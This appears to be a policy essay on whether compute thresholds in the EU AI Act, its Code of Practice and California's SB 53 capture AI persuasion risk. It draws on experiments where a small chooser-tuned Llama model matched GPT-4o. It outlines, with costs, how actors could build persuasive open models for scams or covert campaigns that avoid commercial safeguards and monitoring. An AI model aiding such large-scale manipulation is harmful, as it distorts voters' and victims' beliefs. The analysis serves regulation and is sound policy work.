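| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | No |

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition specifically mentions multi-turn conversations,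 the format that the UK experiments tested.

SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a model committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision. One of those crimes is theft by false pretence, so the law could cover an AI agent that swindled people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, but it would not cover a chatbot that swung an election. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it dropped persuasion from its own framework for not being severe enough.

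### A small model level with GPT-4o

The UK conversation experiments show the clearest mismatch between compute and persuasiveness. Pre-training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth of the EU threshold. With ordinary chat-tuning, the model moved opinions by about 6 pp. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model, trained to predict persuasion, to choose among Llama's possible replies, the effect rose to about 9 pp. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

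GPT-4o used about 51 times as much compute as the Llama model, or 1.7 orders of magnitude more. At 1.59 to 1.83 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, size alone should give GPT-4o a lead of 2.7 to 3.1 points. Choosing the Llama model's replies added about 3 points, enough to cancel that lead.

The same trend predicts little difference in persuasiveness between models below a compute threshold and models at it. If Meta had trained the 8-billion-parameter model with 13 times the compute, enough to reach the EU threshold, the predicted gain would be only about 2 pp. At California's threshold, the gain would be 3.4 to 3.9 pp, about the same as the 3.50 pp difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

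| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No | about 6 pp |
| The same model with chosen replies | 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No | about 9 pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Unclear | 10.5 pp |
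| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 9.1 pp |

The most persuasive model in the table is probably below California's compute threshold, while Grok-3, the only one clearly above it, is about as persuasive as the tuned Llama model. The comparison is approximate because the Llama results come from a different study from the others and OpenAI's undisclosed post-training would count towards California's total. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 also fall on both sides of the threshold, which is a practical problem because SB 53 directs officials to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

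Counting the compute used for fine-tuning, as both laws do, would not have caught the small model. Suppose someone trained an 8-billion-parameter model once on all 56,283 conversations that the team used to teach their chooser, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each. By the usual approximation, that takes

6 × 8 billion × 113 million tokens ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about 140,000 times less than the model's pre-training. Choosing among replies also takes place during the conversation, so the extra computation is not training compute at all.

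One weakness of this example is that a version of GPT-4o, which is above the EU threshold, chose the small model's replies. Someone who copied this setup would depend on a commercial service that could refuse them. The experiment doesn't show whether a small open model could choose replies equally well.

### Do thresholds miss the risk, or were they never meant to catch it?

Singh and colleagues argued, based on the 13-billion-parameter model that overtook GPT-4 at rewriting tweets, that rules based on operation counts alone fail to capture the effects AI can have on society. Their evidence is weaker than the UK result because no people judged the rewrites, but in both experiments targeted training made up for a large difference in size.

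Critics also object to compute thresholds for reasons unrelated to persuasion. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and reinforcement learning undermine the thresholds. The Commission's guidelines partly address distillation by having regulators count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This rule doesn't help with Llama 3.1 8B, which had its own pre-training run on 15.6 trillion tokens.

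The threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement published with the Code, the independent experts who led drafting of the European Commission's chapter wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures other than compute. Raising the threshold would keep the focus on the most advanced models, but it would exempt more of the models that already persuade about as well as those do.

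Defenders can reply that a compute threshold was meant as a first filter, not as a ranking of models by persuasiveness. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the initial threshold should change over time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to capture the most advanced models of the moment. On this view, the threshold identifies a few developers whose models are likely to be capable in many ways, and later tests check those models for particular dangers, including manipulation. Checking compute is also easier than running persuasion experiments on every small model.

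This reply is convincing for risks that need general capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. It works less well for persuasion, because a model that the filter excludes is never tested. Under the Code, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models to count as systemic. If an 8-billion-parameter model can persuade as well as GPT-4o did, that level of persuasion is no longer specific to the most advanced models, although a frontier model with the same tuning might still reach a higher one.

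The Commission can designate smaller models despite the filter, but this may not be practical. The first three criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a copy of the relevant annex, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute. A small model tuned for persuasion would score low on parameters and compute. Later criteria include capability tests and the number of users, but someone running a covert campaign would be unlikely to report either to the Commission. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap in SB 53, which, in AGORA's text, includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

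### Cheap persuasion for many actors

The small model's success leads Hackenburg and colleagues to warn that people with little compute could build persuasive systems from open models and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. Their examples are people promoting radical ideologies and governments stirring up unrest in rival countries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds scams and disinformation, which used to need many human workers.

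The cost of this depends on the starting point. Collecting 56,283 conversations, with opinions recorded before and after, would cost about £113,000 at an illustrative £2 each. A government or national party could easily afford that, but a lone fraudster probably could not. Most of the cost is paid only once, so if someone leaked or published a chooser, everyone else could use it almost for free.

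Many would-be manipulators don't need a small model, because commercial models readily argue for ordinary policy positions. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence also increases its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute would. An open model is more useful for content that companies refuse to produce, such as the conspiracy theories that GPT-5.2 mostly argued against. It also keeps the conversations off a company's servers, where staff might notice a covert campaign.

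Cheap models remove the shortage of skilled persuaders, but persuading someone still requires a conversation, and few people may choose to have one with a campaign's chatbot. This limits scammers less than political campaigns, because a scam can be profitable even if hardly anyone replies.

### How much advantage do the largest models give?

The 2026 study with champion debaters warns that contests of persuasion could "hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems". But the scaling results suggest that access to *some* capable AI matters more than access to the best. AI's lead over elite debaters is as large as the gain the trend predicts from nearly three tenfold increases in compute.

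Suppose two rival campaigns use chatbots with similar post-training, and the weaker chatbot moves people by 9 pp. If the stronger side's model has ten times the compute, each of its conversations moves people 1.6 pp further. The weaker side can make up the difference by reaching 18% more people, or 35% more if the other model has a hundred times the compute. Either gap could decide a very close election, but better-funded or better-organised campaigns have always been able to reach more people than their opponents.

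Compute may therefore concentrate persuasive power less than it concentrates other abilities. Whoever owns the most chips can still run more conversations at once, but the difficulty of reaching willing people is likely to limit them long before the supply of chips does.

### Could private post-training restore the advantage?

GPT-4o's 3.50 pp gain in persuasiveness between versions probably came from post-training that only OpenAI understands. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with private access to such techniques could gain a substantial advantage. A rival with the older version would have to reach over a third more people to have the same total effect.

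This is a good reason not to let weak scaling reassure us about concentrated power. Outsiders can't copy a method they know nothing about, and even the largest Llama model reached only about 9 pp with the uniform chat-tuning researchers used. A company that set out to make its model persuasive might also do much better than OpenAI, since persuasion was probably not the purpose of the GPT-4o update.

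But OpenAI sold the improved model to everyone. A private method gives its owner an advantage only if the company keeps the resulting model to itself, reserves it for favoured clients, or uses its public chatbot to steer users. The advantage may also be short-lived, because researchers outside the company raised a small model's effect by about 3 pp with a fairly simple method. It is unknown how quickly others could match a technique developed with a frontier company's data and staff. That speed matters more for the concentration of power than how steeply persuasiveness rises with scale.

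Compute thresholds are more useful against this danger than against widespread misuse. The companies most likely to hold private post-training methods also train the largest models, so the EU's threshold already covers most of them. The Code gives concentration of power as an example of a risk that signatories should consider. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, usually every three months. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out influence over public opinion.

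### Alternatives to counting compute

A regulator could test persuasiveness directly, as the US government now does with hacking. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark that measures when a model becomes dangerous is a sturdier basis for oversight than the 2023 order was. For persuasion, the equivalent would be a randomised experiment with a few thousand people, repeated after major changes in post-training. A frontier developer could afford this, but the regulator would have to set the issues, audience and control group in advance. Otherwise the developer could pick a setting in which few people change their minds, such as chatbots arguing with Americans about presidential candidates, where most didn't.

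The Code already requires something close to this for manipulation. Signatories must test a model at its strongest, using fine-tuning and prompts at least as good as those a realistic misuser could manage. A test of Llama 3.1 8B as released would have missed the gain from choosing among its replies. But the Code also lets a developer do less for a model that scores no higher than an existing safe model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. The quickest benchmarks of persuasion use AI judges, which rank frontier models inconsistently, so a more persuasive model could pass as equally safe.

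Rules on use apply whatever the size of the model. A separate chapter of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. In the United States, the June 2026 order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws that include the wire fraud statute. A similar priority for AI-run scams would cover someone using a private 8-billion-parameter model, whom a compute threshold can't reach. Such rules depend on catching the operator, though, so a foreign government running a covert campaign has little to fear from them.

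Disclosure can mean telling the public about a model or telling users that they are talking to one. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model above the threshold. The GPT-4o update shows why that could be valuable, because the newer version was more persuasive and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. But SB 53 does not require developers to measure persuasiveness or accuracy. Labelling chatbots probably wouldn't make them less persuasive, since Chen and colleagues found that people were persuaded just as much when they knew they were talking to an AI. Labels might still help, because many people dislike the idea of a campaign contacting them through a bot and could decline the conversation.

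Monitoring means looking for harm after release instead of predicting it from a model's size or test scores. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents. For commercial chatbots, this could reveal the campaigns and covert influence operations that reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But a developer can't see what people do with an open model on their own computers. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical incidents with models below the threshold, but doesn't require it. For those models, the messaging services and social networks where the conversations take place are better placed than the developer to notice many accounts pushing the same position, whichever model writes the messages.
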